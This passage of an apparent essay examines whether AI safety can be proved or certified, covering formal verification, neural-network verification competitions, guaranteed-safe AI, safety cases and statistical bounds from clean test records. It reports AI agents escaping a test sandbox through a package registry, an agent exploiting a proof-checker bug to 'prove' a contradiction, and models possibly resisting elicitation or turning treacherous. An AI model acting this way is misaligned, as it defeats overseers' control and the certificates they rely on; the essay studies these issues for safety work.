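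The conclusion "Do not build it" needs an extra premise, that nobody should build a system unless they can be certain it will do no harm. Applied to everything, this premise would have ruled out the phone apps that Alfonseca and colleagues mention. Yampolskiy would limit it to threats to human existence, because he thinks there is "no such thing as partial safety" for them. But reducing the chance of extinction from one in two to one in a million would make us safer. The possibility of extinction may well justify a very strict standard, but Turing's theorem doesn't help to justify it, because the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence.

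## The view that AI safety can be proved mathematically

Undecidability rules out a method that can determine for every program whether it is safe, but people have proved particular programs safe for decades. Some researchers think the same could be done for AI. In their view, "no input makes this system cause harm" can be a provable negative, like "there is no largest prime", as long as engineers design the system with a proof in mind.

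### How a finite proof covers every input

Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property of a program's state (everything the program has in memory at a given moment). Kang and Kim list three conditions: the invariant holds when the program starts, every step preserves it, and it rules out a violation. Each condition concerns one moment or one step, so people can check it from the code without running the program. If the first two conditions are met, the invariant holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for as long as the program runs.

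Suppose a neural network controls a hospital drug pump. Once an hour it reads the patient's measurements and produces a number y, the millilitres of drug to give. Nobody understands how the network arrives at y, so the engineers put a line of ordinary code, called a clamp, between the network and the pump:

dose = min(10, max(0, y)).

The clamp turns any y below 0 into 0 and any y above 10 into 10, and leaves other values unchanged. The invariant is that the dose is between 0 and 10. The dose is 0 when the machine starts, and each step replaces it with the clamp's output, which is between 0 and 10 whatever y was. So the dose stays in that range for every patient and every hour. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would still hold if somebody retrained the network or replaced it with one designed to harm patients.

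Finding an invariant can be harder than this. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and keeps adding 2, and we want to prove that x is never 7. "x is not 7" is true at every step, but it fails as an invariant because it allows x to be 5, and the next step would then make x 7. "x is even" works, and it is easier to prove even though it is a stronger claim than the one we wanted. Much of the work in verifying real software is finding such stronger claims.

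Sometimes engineers have to change the program. If doctors also want to limit the total dose over a course of treatment to 100 millilitres, the clamp isn't enough, since eleven hours at the maximum dose would exceed that limit. But the code can keep a running total t and limit each dose to the smaller of 10 and 100 − t. Adding at most 100 − t to t can never give more than 100, so "t is at most 100" is now an invariant.

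None of this shows that 10 millilitres an hour is harmless. It might be fine for an adult but fatal for a newborn, or dangerous alongside another drug. A dose of 0 could kill a patient who needs the drug, and the proof would still hold if the network gave every patient 0. A doctor chose the limit of 10 from experience with other patients. The proof replaces the claim "this pump will never hurt anybody" with the claim "no dose between 0 and 10 will ever hurt anybody", which is much easier to study but is still universal and rests on induction. As with Hales's premise about fossils, the link between the two claims is the place to look for mistakes.

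### Programs that people have proved correct

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein, whom Yampolskiy quotes on unverifiable systems, finished a proof that its code does what its specification describes. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 200,000 lines. Ordinary operating systems have tens of millions of lines, and nobody has verified one.

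CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Xavier Leroy, who developed it, proved that the translated program behaves as the original does. In 2009 the project came to about 42,000 lines, around three quarters of them proof. The theorem covers only the translation, so if the original program deletes all your files, the translated one will too.

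The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want AI to do the formal verification. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they call the effort behind the verified kernel seL4 "gargantuan" and say AI would have to build such systems quickly and at scale. That looks less speculative now that OpenAI has released mathematical proofs by its model.

### Proofs about neural networks

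The pump proof does not require analyzing the network. Proving something about the network is harder, because nobody wrote its steps with a reason in mind. But a trained network is a long series of arithmetic operations, so software can calculate limits on its outputs.

Suppose a network has one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is a + b, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This limit is too loose because a and b are never both positive. We can get a tighter one by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and the output is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0 and the output is also at most 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the proof is complete.

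Verification tools do something similar with much tighter limits and many more splits. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units like these could, at worst, need 2³⁰⁰ cases.

The standard test problems come from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters, and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is, roughly, that the network won't advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers proved some properties and found counterexamples to others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and some never finished.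 The competition gives tools about two minutes for each of its 186 questions about these networks.

The largest network in the most recent competition, held in July 2026, was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tools were given 18 questions on this network, each about whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one picture could make the network misclassify it. The network's inclusion doesn't mean the tools could answer them, and even a complete set of answers would cover only slightly altered versions of a few pictures.

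The entries closest to a modern chatbot were two vision transformers, since large language models are also transformers. The people who proposed the two entries made them unusually small, with at most 76,000 parameters, because transformers are difficult to verify. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many.

Another of the competition's problems shows that size is only part of the difficulty. Its proposers wanted guarantees that a chatbot would recognise when somebody asked whether it was a robot. A separate program turned each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classified the list. The proposers generated many rewordings of a question, drew the smallest box containing all their lists, and asked the tools to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly. Such a proof covers infinitely many points,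 most of which don't correspond to any sentence. But nobody has listed all the ways to ask whether something is a robot, and the proof doesn't cover wordings that the proposers didn't think of and that fall outside the box.

### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect people to verify large neural networks directly, because they think the insides of language models are too messy. They think the powerful systems people deploy should generally not be neural networks. Instead, AI would discover useful knowledge and methods and turn them into proof-carrying code, which is ordinary code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would check the proof and run only code that passes, so a DNA synthesis machine, for example, wouldn't operate without a proof of safety. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

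This scheme is attractive because people wouldn't have to trust the AI. A simple program can check a proof that it could never have found itself. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even the cleverest AI can't prove something false or do something that a proof rules out. They also argue that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AI will very likely find a way in. This last claim is too strong, since some safe programs have no proof of safety, and others may lack one only because nobody has tried to verify them. But it is a reasonable warning about large, complicated systems, where a determined attacker often finds a weakness.

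*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of approaches. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof that the system will never violate the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

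A self-driving car on a motorway gives a small example. The specification is that it never runs into the car ahead. The world model assumes that our car starts braking within half a second and slows by at least 6 metres per second every second, while the car ahead slows by at most 8. If both cars are travelling at speed v, ours can stop in time as long as the gap between them is at least

v × 0.5 + v²/(2 × 6) − v²/(2 × 8).

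At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) this comes to about 34 metres. The verifier checks that a short piece of code always brakes before the gap gets too small, and a neural network can do the rest of the driving. Like the clamp, this works no matter how badly the network drives, because the code can override it.

However, the proof depends on the numbers in the model. If worn tyres mean that our car slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 109 metres. The code also relies on a measurement of the gap, which in practice may come from another neural network that processes camera images. The specification covers only one kind of accident, so the car could obey it and still hit a child who runs into the road.

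### Modelling the physical world

The main objection to this programme is that proofs are about mathematical objects, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on part of the electronics that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This showed that the design had no errors of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor would fail on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

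The objection is more serious for the dangers that Tegmark and Omohundro most want to prevent. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus requires a precise account of which sequences are dangerous, and this depends on how human bodies react to them. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has tens of trillions of cells. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation. When Google's researchers and their colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, they produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

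Defenders of the programme reply that a proof doesn't need a simulation. Physicists can work out the farthest a weight on an ideal spring will ever travel without simulating its motion. Its total energy E is an invariant, meaning that it never changes. Stretching the spring by a distance x takes energy ½kx², where k is the stiffness of the spring, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). This is a good answer to the claim that people can only predict physical systems by simulating them, but it only helps where somebody has found a suitable invariant, and nobody has found one for the effects of an unfamiliar virus on a person.

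A more practical reply is to prove something simpler. A synthesis machine could be built to make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could prove that the software obeys the list, and this may be well worth doing. But the machine would no longer be much use for research on new sequences, and people would still have to decide, without a proof, what goes on the list.

Defenders also point to bridges, which engineers design using formulas and safety margins, and which very seldom fall down. Engineers could turn these rules into formal statements, and a computer could check that every new design obeys them. But engineers wrote the rules for designers who want the bridge to stand, so a hostile AI could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. The defenders accept this and say it is why people need proofs that cover everything an adversary could do. Such proofs require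 people to first write down everything the adversary could do, which is possible for an attack on a code or a piece of software but much more difficult for a bridge.

A similar difference arises between protecting a program and protecting everyone else from it. Proving that a program will do what its owner wants, whatever messages it receives, is a well-defined task. Proving that it will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to crash somebody else's database is much harder, because the proof would have to cover the other database, including its undiscovered bugs. Most fears about powerful AI concern the harm it could do to others.

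Users also can't easily tell whether the machine they are using matches the one in the proof, and if they are using a chatbot on a company's server, they can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware would help because it would check the proof before running the code, but everyone would then have to trust the people who made the hardware.

Several people in this debate would accept the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety if the listed assumptions are true. This seems a fair description of what the programme offers. It is a weaker guarantee than the title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper suggests, but it still gives critics a definite list of assumptions to examine.

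### Where risk remains after a proof

Kang and Kim identify four places where a system can still go wrong after somebody has proved it safe.

The program that checks proofs can itself have bugs. In 2026 the developers of Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used for its manuscripts, fixed a bug that could make Lean's core accept an invalid proof. An OpenAI model had helped find it. A later release fixed three more problems, which were found when AI systems deliberately attacked the checker. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to "prove" a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker with such a bug could accept a proof that any system is safe.

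Bugs in proof checkers weaken the claim that even a superintelligent AI can't fake a proof. Such an AI can't prove a falsehood, but it might find a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof, and a dangerous AI that needed a certificate would have a reason to look for one. People can reduce this risk by keeping the core of the checker small and running every proof through a second, independently written checker. After fixing a bug, they can also recheck all the old proofs.

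The neural network verifiers have the same problem, so the competition includes questions meant to expose their errors. In one set, every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof almost certainly has a bug. The scoring also discourages mistakes, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because it can produce a counterexample that everyone can check. In 2026, a verifier that researchers had created in two months with an AI coding assistant took second place.

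A proof is worthless if the axioms it starts from contradict each other. If they are consistent, any claim they prove of the form "no input ever produces a violation" is true. Suppose a theory proved a program safe, but some input x led to a violation after s steps. Running the program on x for s steps would show the violation, and that finite calculation would itself be a proof in the theory that the program is unsafe, so the theory would contradict itself. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some doubt always remains. But every proof in the theory relies on its consistency, and logicians have studied that assumption for about a century, so few people concerned about AI need to worry about it.

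A proof that a system meets its specification may not establish what people wanted. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that it is easy to write a specification saying that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock with that code could meet the specification and still be easy to open, because the code is easy to guess.

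A proof about a mathematical model may not hold for the deployed system if the two don't match. In the pump example, the proof treated the network's output y as an ordinary number. But computers use a special value called "not a number" for the result of a meaningless calculation, such as 0 divided by 0, and any test of whether this value is greater or less than something comes out false. If the programmer wrote the clamp as two tests, "is y above 10?" and "is y below 0?", both would come out false, and the clamp would pass the value on to the pump. The proof would still be correct for ordinary numbers, but it would not cover this case.

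The verification competition had a similar problem, because many tools analyse networks as if computers did exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for rounding when checking counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the same software. They admit that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't settle the right answer in the closest cases.

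The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 is a much more serious example. Kang and Kim attribute the failure of OpenAI's sandbox to a mismatch between model and system. The tests relied on the assumption that the registry through which the agents escaped only delivered software packages, but the registry OpenAI had installed could do more. If someone had proved the sandbox safe on that assumption, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

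Nobody had proved the sandbox safe, so the breach doesn't count against proofs the way a verified system's failure would. It is hard to say whether a proof would have helped. A sandbox is secure only if every route out passes through its controls, and proving that requires listing the routes and stating what can pass along each. The engineers might have noticed their mistake while making that list, or they might have repeated it in the proof.

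### What people can write down and prove

Whether somebody can prove a safety claim depends on whether anyone can state it precisely, and then on how large the system is.

| Claim | Can anyone state it precisely? | Has anyone proved it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pump's dose stays between 0 and 10 | Yes | Yes, in a few lines, if y is an ordinary number |
| The kernel's code does what its specification describes | Yes | Yes, for seL4 |
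| A collision-avoidance network never gives certain advice in certain positions | Yes | Yes, for some properties of networks with about 13,000 parameters |
| Tiny changes to this picture never change an image classifier's answer | Yes | For small networks, and tools are now trying much larger ones |
| No program in the sandbox can affect anything outside it | Yes, for a model of the sandbox | Possible for simple designs, but the model must match the real sandbox |
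| A chatbot never helps anybody to make a weapon | No | No |
| No use of this system ever leads to harm | No | No |

The first five claims are about numbers or the behaviour of software, but the sixth depends on what a text means and what its reader already knows. If a company filtered out every chatbot answer containing a certain word, it could prove that the word will never appear, but the user could still get the same information in other words. Asking a second AI to judge whether each answer is dangerous would probably work better, but then the company could prove only that the chatbot never gives an answer the second AI rejects.

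The last claim is the strongest form of "this system is safe". Stating it precisely would require defining harm and what it means for an action to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that theoretical proposals exist for both but that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or having a computer learn a range of them. This would reduce the damage from a mistake in any one specification, but only if the others don't all contain the same mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim to have a specification for "harmless", and a better theorem prover wouldn't provide one.

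## The view that a safety claim is a claim about acceptable risk

People who certify machines would mostly say that a safety claim is about how much risk remains and whether people should accept it, so nobody needs to prove that no use of a system ever leads to harm. People call lifts, ladders and vaccines safe even though they all occasionally hurt someone. On this view, one person falling off a ladder doesn't refute the claim that ladders are safe.

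### What officials mean by "safe"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. ISO/IEC had already defined safety in similar terms in 1986, as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm". The guide advises writers to avoid the word "safety" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk.

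The guide also describes "safe" as being protected from "recognized hazards", which is slightly different. Asbestos insulation was killing people before anyone knew it, so it was safe by this second definition until somebody recognised the hazard, though never by the first. The first definition is more useful for AI, because people are still discovering new ways for AI systems to fail, and a product shouldn't count as safer because nobody has studied it.

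The best-known legal statement of this view comes from a case about benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, wanted to cut the limit for airborne benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He held that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. Only four of the nine Justices joined that passage, and they were interpreting one statute.

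Stevens also gave a rough scale for significant risk. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The benzene dispute fell between these two. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, over a working life of 45 years. So people who agree that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", and who accept the same estimate of the risk, can still disagree about whether a workplace is safe.

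Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the worse a failure would be, the lower its probability should be. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, and each kind of catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

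The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident in every million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aeroplane's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The calculation used rough, round numbers, but the FAA has kept the figure because aeroplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

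If a thousand aeroplanes each fly for 60,000 hours, and a hundred kinds of failure each occur at the limit of one in a billion flight hours, there will be about six crashes. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations, but nobody who accepts them can claim that a crash is impossible.

### Safe for what, and from what

A regulator can set a numerical limit on the risk from aeroplanes because everyone knows what aeroplanes are for and what a crash is. A forum post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, argues that safety claims about AI models usually specify neither the intended use nor what counts as failure. It gives the example of a metal rod, which engineers can rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range. If the rod bends too far in a test, it fails, and passing is informative only because it could have failed. When a company releases a language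 model without clearly stating what people can safely use it for or what would count as failure, nobody can check the claim that it is safe.

Some readers objected that the same rod will hold up the same car whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another noted that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe to be near, though there is no standard for bears. The post's author accepted that whether a thing is safe and what people are entitled to claim about it are different questions, and suggested a narrower title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in some specific way if nobody can say how it might be unsafe in that way. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it is a fair criticism of people who call a model safe when they mean only that nobody has convinced them it will hurt anyone.

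A further objection was that if a product killed 99% of life on Earth within ten years, almost everybody would call it unsafe without needing further specification. The author agreed that this is an informal but concrete way of being unsafe. This suggests that the worst harms are the easiest to specify, since people disagree about whether a chatbot's flattery harms its users but not about whether human extinction is a harm.

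### Rewriting the strongest claim

In its strongest form, "this system is safe" means that no input, in any situation, leads to harm. Adding restrictions one at a time turns this into a claim people can check. Suppose a company wants to give the pharmacists in a chain of shops an AI assistant that answers questions about which medicines are dangerous to take together.

1. **Version.** "No input to version 4 of the assistant, in any situation, leads to harm." The company no longer claims anything about version 5, or about version 4 after somebody has retrained it or connected it to other software.
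2. **Users.** "No question that the chain's pharmacists ask version 4 at work leads to harm." This leaves out customers, hackers and anybody else who gets hold of a copy.
3. **Period.** "No question that they ask it during 2027 leads to harm." The company gives up 2028, when doctors may be prescribing medicines that the assistant has no information about.
4. **Harm.** "During 2027 it never tells them that two medicines are fine together when the national reference book lists the pair as dangerous." Wrong doses, leaked patient records and dangerous pairs that the book omits no longer count.
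5. **Rate.** "During 2027 it makes that mistake in at most one answer in 100,000." The company no longer promises anything to each individual patient. If the pharmacists ask a million questions, ten answers could be wrong and the claim would still be true.

The first four restrictions leave the claim universal, so one wrong answer would refute it. But they shrink the set from all possible inputs to perhaps a million questions, few enough for somebody to check every answer. Nobody can do that until the end of 2027, and the company has to decide before then whether to release the assistant. It therefore has to use the assistant's answers to other questions to predict how it will answer these.

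The fifth restriction changes the logic. Write V(i) for "the assistant makes the mistake on question i", where i is a question picked at random from those the pharmacists will ask. The claim is now

Pr(V(i)) ≤ 1/100,000.

A single wrong answer no longer refutes this claim, but a sample of questions can support it. The number of tests needed grows as the tolerated rate shrinks. The average can also hide a concentrated risk. If all ten wrong answers concerned the same two medicines, the claim would be true but the assistant would be dangerous for anyone who takes both.

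A company could abuse these restrictions by excluding whoever is likely to get hurt. ISO/IEC tries to prevent this by requiring writers of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that a product's maker didn't intend but could predict. Pharmacists will probably ask about their dog's tablets, and on a busy day one of them will let a customer type. A company that knows this can't fairly exclude these uses. It also has to defend the step from the reference book to the patients, just as the makers of the drug pump have to defend choosing 10 millilitres.

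### Safety cases

The rewritten claim still needs support. Several industries provide it in a document called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for advanced AI might look like. The developer argues that the probability of the AI causing a catastrophe during a stated "deployment window" is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. Worse catastrophes should have lower thresholds. The developer first says what it wants to deploy and where, then replaces the claim that the AI won't cause a catastrophe with claims that specific outcomes won't occur, such as the model's weights (the numbers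 that make up a trained model) leaving the company's server. After justifying its assumptions about the setting, it estimates the risk from each part of the system and then from the parts acting together.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible safety arguments by comparing the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't steal it (inability), in jail (control), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security firm may say the diamond is secure (deference, which for AI means relying on the judgment of a trusted AI adviser). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as AI becomes more capable.

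Others soon built on this work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the conclusion of a safety case as "safe enough to deploy in a given way". *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose unacceptable cyber risks.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that this literature has borrowed the name without enough of the method. In their view, an aeroplane engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it doesn't fail when tested. They complain that AI safety cases present a system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. They also criticise the cyber template's claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", because it rests directly on evidence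 with no argument in between. In addition, "no risk" is the kind of claim that safety cases are supposed to replace.

They want the case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the developer retires the system. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this view, because it happened during a test. Clymer and colleagues count a company's internal use of a model as deployment, but they focus on the decision to deploy and say less about how the company builds the model.

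### The premises of an inability argument

An inability argument concludes that the AI couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Several of the premises that Clymer and colleagues list for it are universal claims, although it looks like the most straightforward kind of argument because testers can see what the AI fails to do.

| Premise | Still universal? |
|---|---|
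| Testers have listed strategies by which users or the AI could cause the harm | No, they can show the list |
| An AI that fails the test tasks couldn't carry out any strategy on the list | Yes, it covers every way of carrying out each strategy |
| The AI fails the test tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them | No, it reports the results of particular tests |
| That training would have brought out the ability if the AI had it | Yes, it covers every method of bringing out the ability |
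| The AI will stay incapable throughout the deployment window | Yes, it covers every change to the AI during that time |
| The testers are competitive with users and the AI at thinking of strategies | Yes, in effect: nobody will find a workable strategy that the testers missed |

The test tasks stand in for things that are too dangerous to try. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a set of questions about developing bioweapons. A model that gets fewer than half of them right presumably can't supply a terrorist with a complete recipe. But it might still help a terrorist who already knows most of the recipe, so the testers have to argue that failing the questions rules out that kind of help too.

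Training the model on examples is meant to reveal abilities that don't show up in ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues say it could still miss some. The model might be able to do the task in a way that the examples don't show, there might be too few examples, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Relying on this training means assuming that none of these problems occurs, and they admit that researchers don't yet understand these assumptions well.

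They also admit that red teams, the testers who play the part of an attacker, "will inevitably miss threat vectors". So the developer claims only that the testers were "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the system, not that they considered all the relevant strategies. This is more honest, but it gives the same assurance only if no attacker with more time or better software thinks of something the testers didn't. To support the claim, a developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe.

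When these premises are believable, it is because the margin of safety is large. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the AI on much easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails those too, a missed strategy or a cleverer prompt would have to make a very large difference before anyone got hurt. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the testers overlooked. This argument resembles a proof, though it isn't one, because a single fact about the system covers a great many cases.

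The margin shrinks as AI improves. Clymer and colleagues thought that any AI able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities, so inability arguments would no longer apply. For hacking, that has already happened with some models. OpenAI can't argue that the models it was testing in July 2026 are incapable of breaking into a company, so it has to argue that its restrictions will hold or that the models won't try to misbehave. The first argument again needs testers who match the attackers. The second has to account for what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, inputs too rare for testers to come across but common enough that somebody eventually will.

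### When the harm is extinction

The main objection to this view is that it works for pharmacies and aeroplanes but not for the harm that worries people most. Everyone agrees that the tolerated rate should fall as the harm gets worse. If a company applied the 0.1% threshold to human extinction, it would be accepting eight million expected deaths, given a population of about eight billion. Clymer and colleagues say that total human disempowerment should have a much lower threshold than lesser harms. Aviation gives some idea of how much lower. A one in a billion chance per hour of losing an airliner with 300 people on board comes to 0.0000003 expected deaths an hour. For extinction to cause no more expected deaths than that, its probability would have to stay below about one in three trillion a year. The limit could be set without counting expected deaths, but most other methods would also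 give a very small number.

Claiming that something has less than a one in three trillion chance of happening is hardly different from claiming that it will never happen, and is nearly as hard to support. Britain's regulators could start from the number of accidents aeroplanes were already having, but there is no such number for extinctions. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues that AI companies' policies on global catastrophes fail in several places to meet even the basic standards of a mature industry. MIRI praises Anthropic for admitting in its policy, as it stood then, that no test will reliably reveal everything an advanced AI can do. But the policy also relied on a "comprehensive assessment" to argue that dangerous capabilities were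 still far enough away.

Aviation doesn't establish its very low failure probabilities by testing either. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and relies mainly on a design rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires several failures at once, engineers can multiply their probabilities. Three safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times will all fail together once in a billion times, as long as their failures are independent.

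AI developers could use the same method, but independence would be harder to achieve. The FAA warns that even in aircraft, failures that look independent may have a common cause. An AI trying to get past all three safeguards would be a common cause, and so would a weakness it shared with a second AI that monitors it.

Defenders of the view also reply that nobody has to support a claim about all users for all time. A company could give its new model to a thousand vetted scientists for three months, run it only on its own servers and log everything. It would then need a safety case only for those scientists and those months, and would have to make the case again before extending the period. Clymer and colleagues want independent auditors to watch throughout, and the certificate to be revoked as soon as the argument stops holding. These limits make several of the universal premises much more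 modest, because there are fewer users to worry about and nobody is likely to invent a much better way of bringing out hidden abilities in three months.

The reply works well for harms that build up slowly or give some warning, and less well for extinction. A company that accepted a 0.1% chance of extinction every year for fifty years would be accepting a total chance of nearly 5%. Renewal also assumes that the company can withdraw the model when the three months are up, which it can't do once somebody has published or stolen the weights. And if an AI is capable of the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes, its good behaviour among the scientists is weak evidence of what it will do later.

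Very small probabilities aren't always hard to establish, so the objection goes too far if it implies that they are. Everyone is sure that a pocket calculator won't wipe out humanity next year, and nobody needed to run three trillion tests, because a calculator can only do arithmetic. GPT-2 is a weaker example. People can justify a tiny probability when they know something about the system that rules out the harm, as Bethe and his colleagues did for the atomic bomb. Nobody knows anything like that about a model that can already break into companies. Limiting such a model to a thousand scientists for three months helps only if the model can't get around the limits, which is another universal claim that the company would have to show.

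## How much a clean test record can show

If a company states its safety claim as a limit on a rate, such as the pharmacists' assistant making at most one mistake in 100,000 answers, a clean record can support it. A clean record is a series of tests in which nobody observed a harmful outcome. Dijkstra's remark that testing never shows the absence of bugs still holds, but the company only has to show how high the rate could be, and there is a simple formula for that.

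### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes harm in a fraction p of its uses, and testers try it n times. If each trial is an independent random draw from those uses, the chance that one trial is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is large this number is tiny, so a clean record would be a great surprise. When p is small a clean record is what anyone would expect. In between, there is a value of p at which a clean record has exactly a 5% chance, and to find it we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

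p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule of three for doctors in 1983. Under this rule, if 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the 95% upper bound on the stroke rate is about 1%.

That bound means that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. The probability that the rate is that high also depends on what people knew beforehand, as it did for the empty searches for a teapot. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be harmless and to cause harm once in every 1,000 uses. After 520 clean trials, the probability that the model is harmful falls only from 50% to 37%. If the regulator had instead been worried about harm once in every 100 uses, the same trials would reduce the probability to about half a percent.

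*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint, applies the rule of three to tests such as AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts that try to get a model to give harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers to these prompts has a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on its rate of harmful answers. Over a million similar requests, that bound allows for up to 5,700 harmful answers.

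### How often a bad system passes

A false certification happens when a system has a clean record even though its true rate of harm is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 harmful answer in 2,000 and a model's true rate is 1 in 1,000. Its chance of passing a test of 520 prompts with a clean record is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. The table gives this chance for other test sizes and rates.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Passes if the true rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
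|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% |

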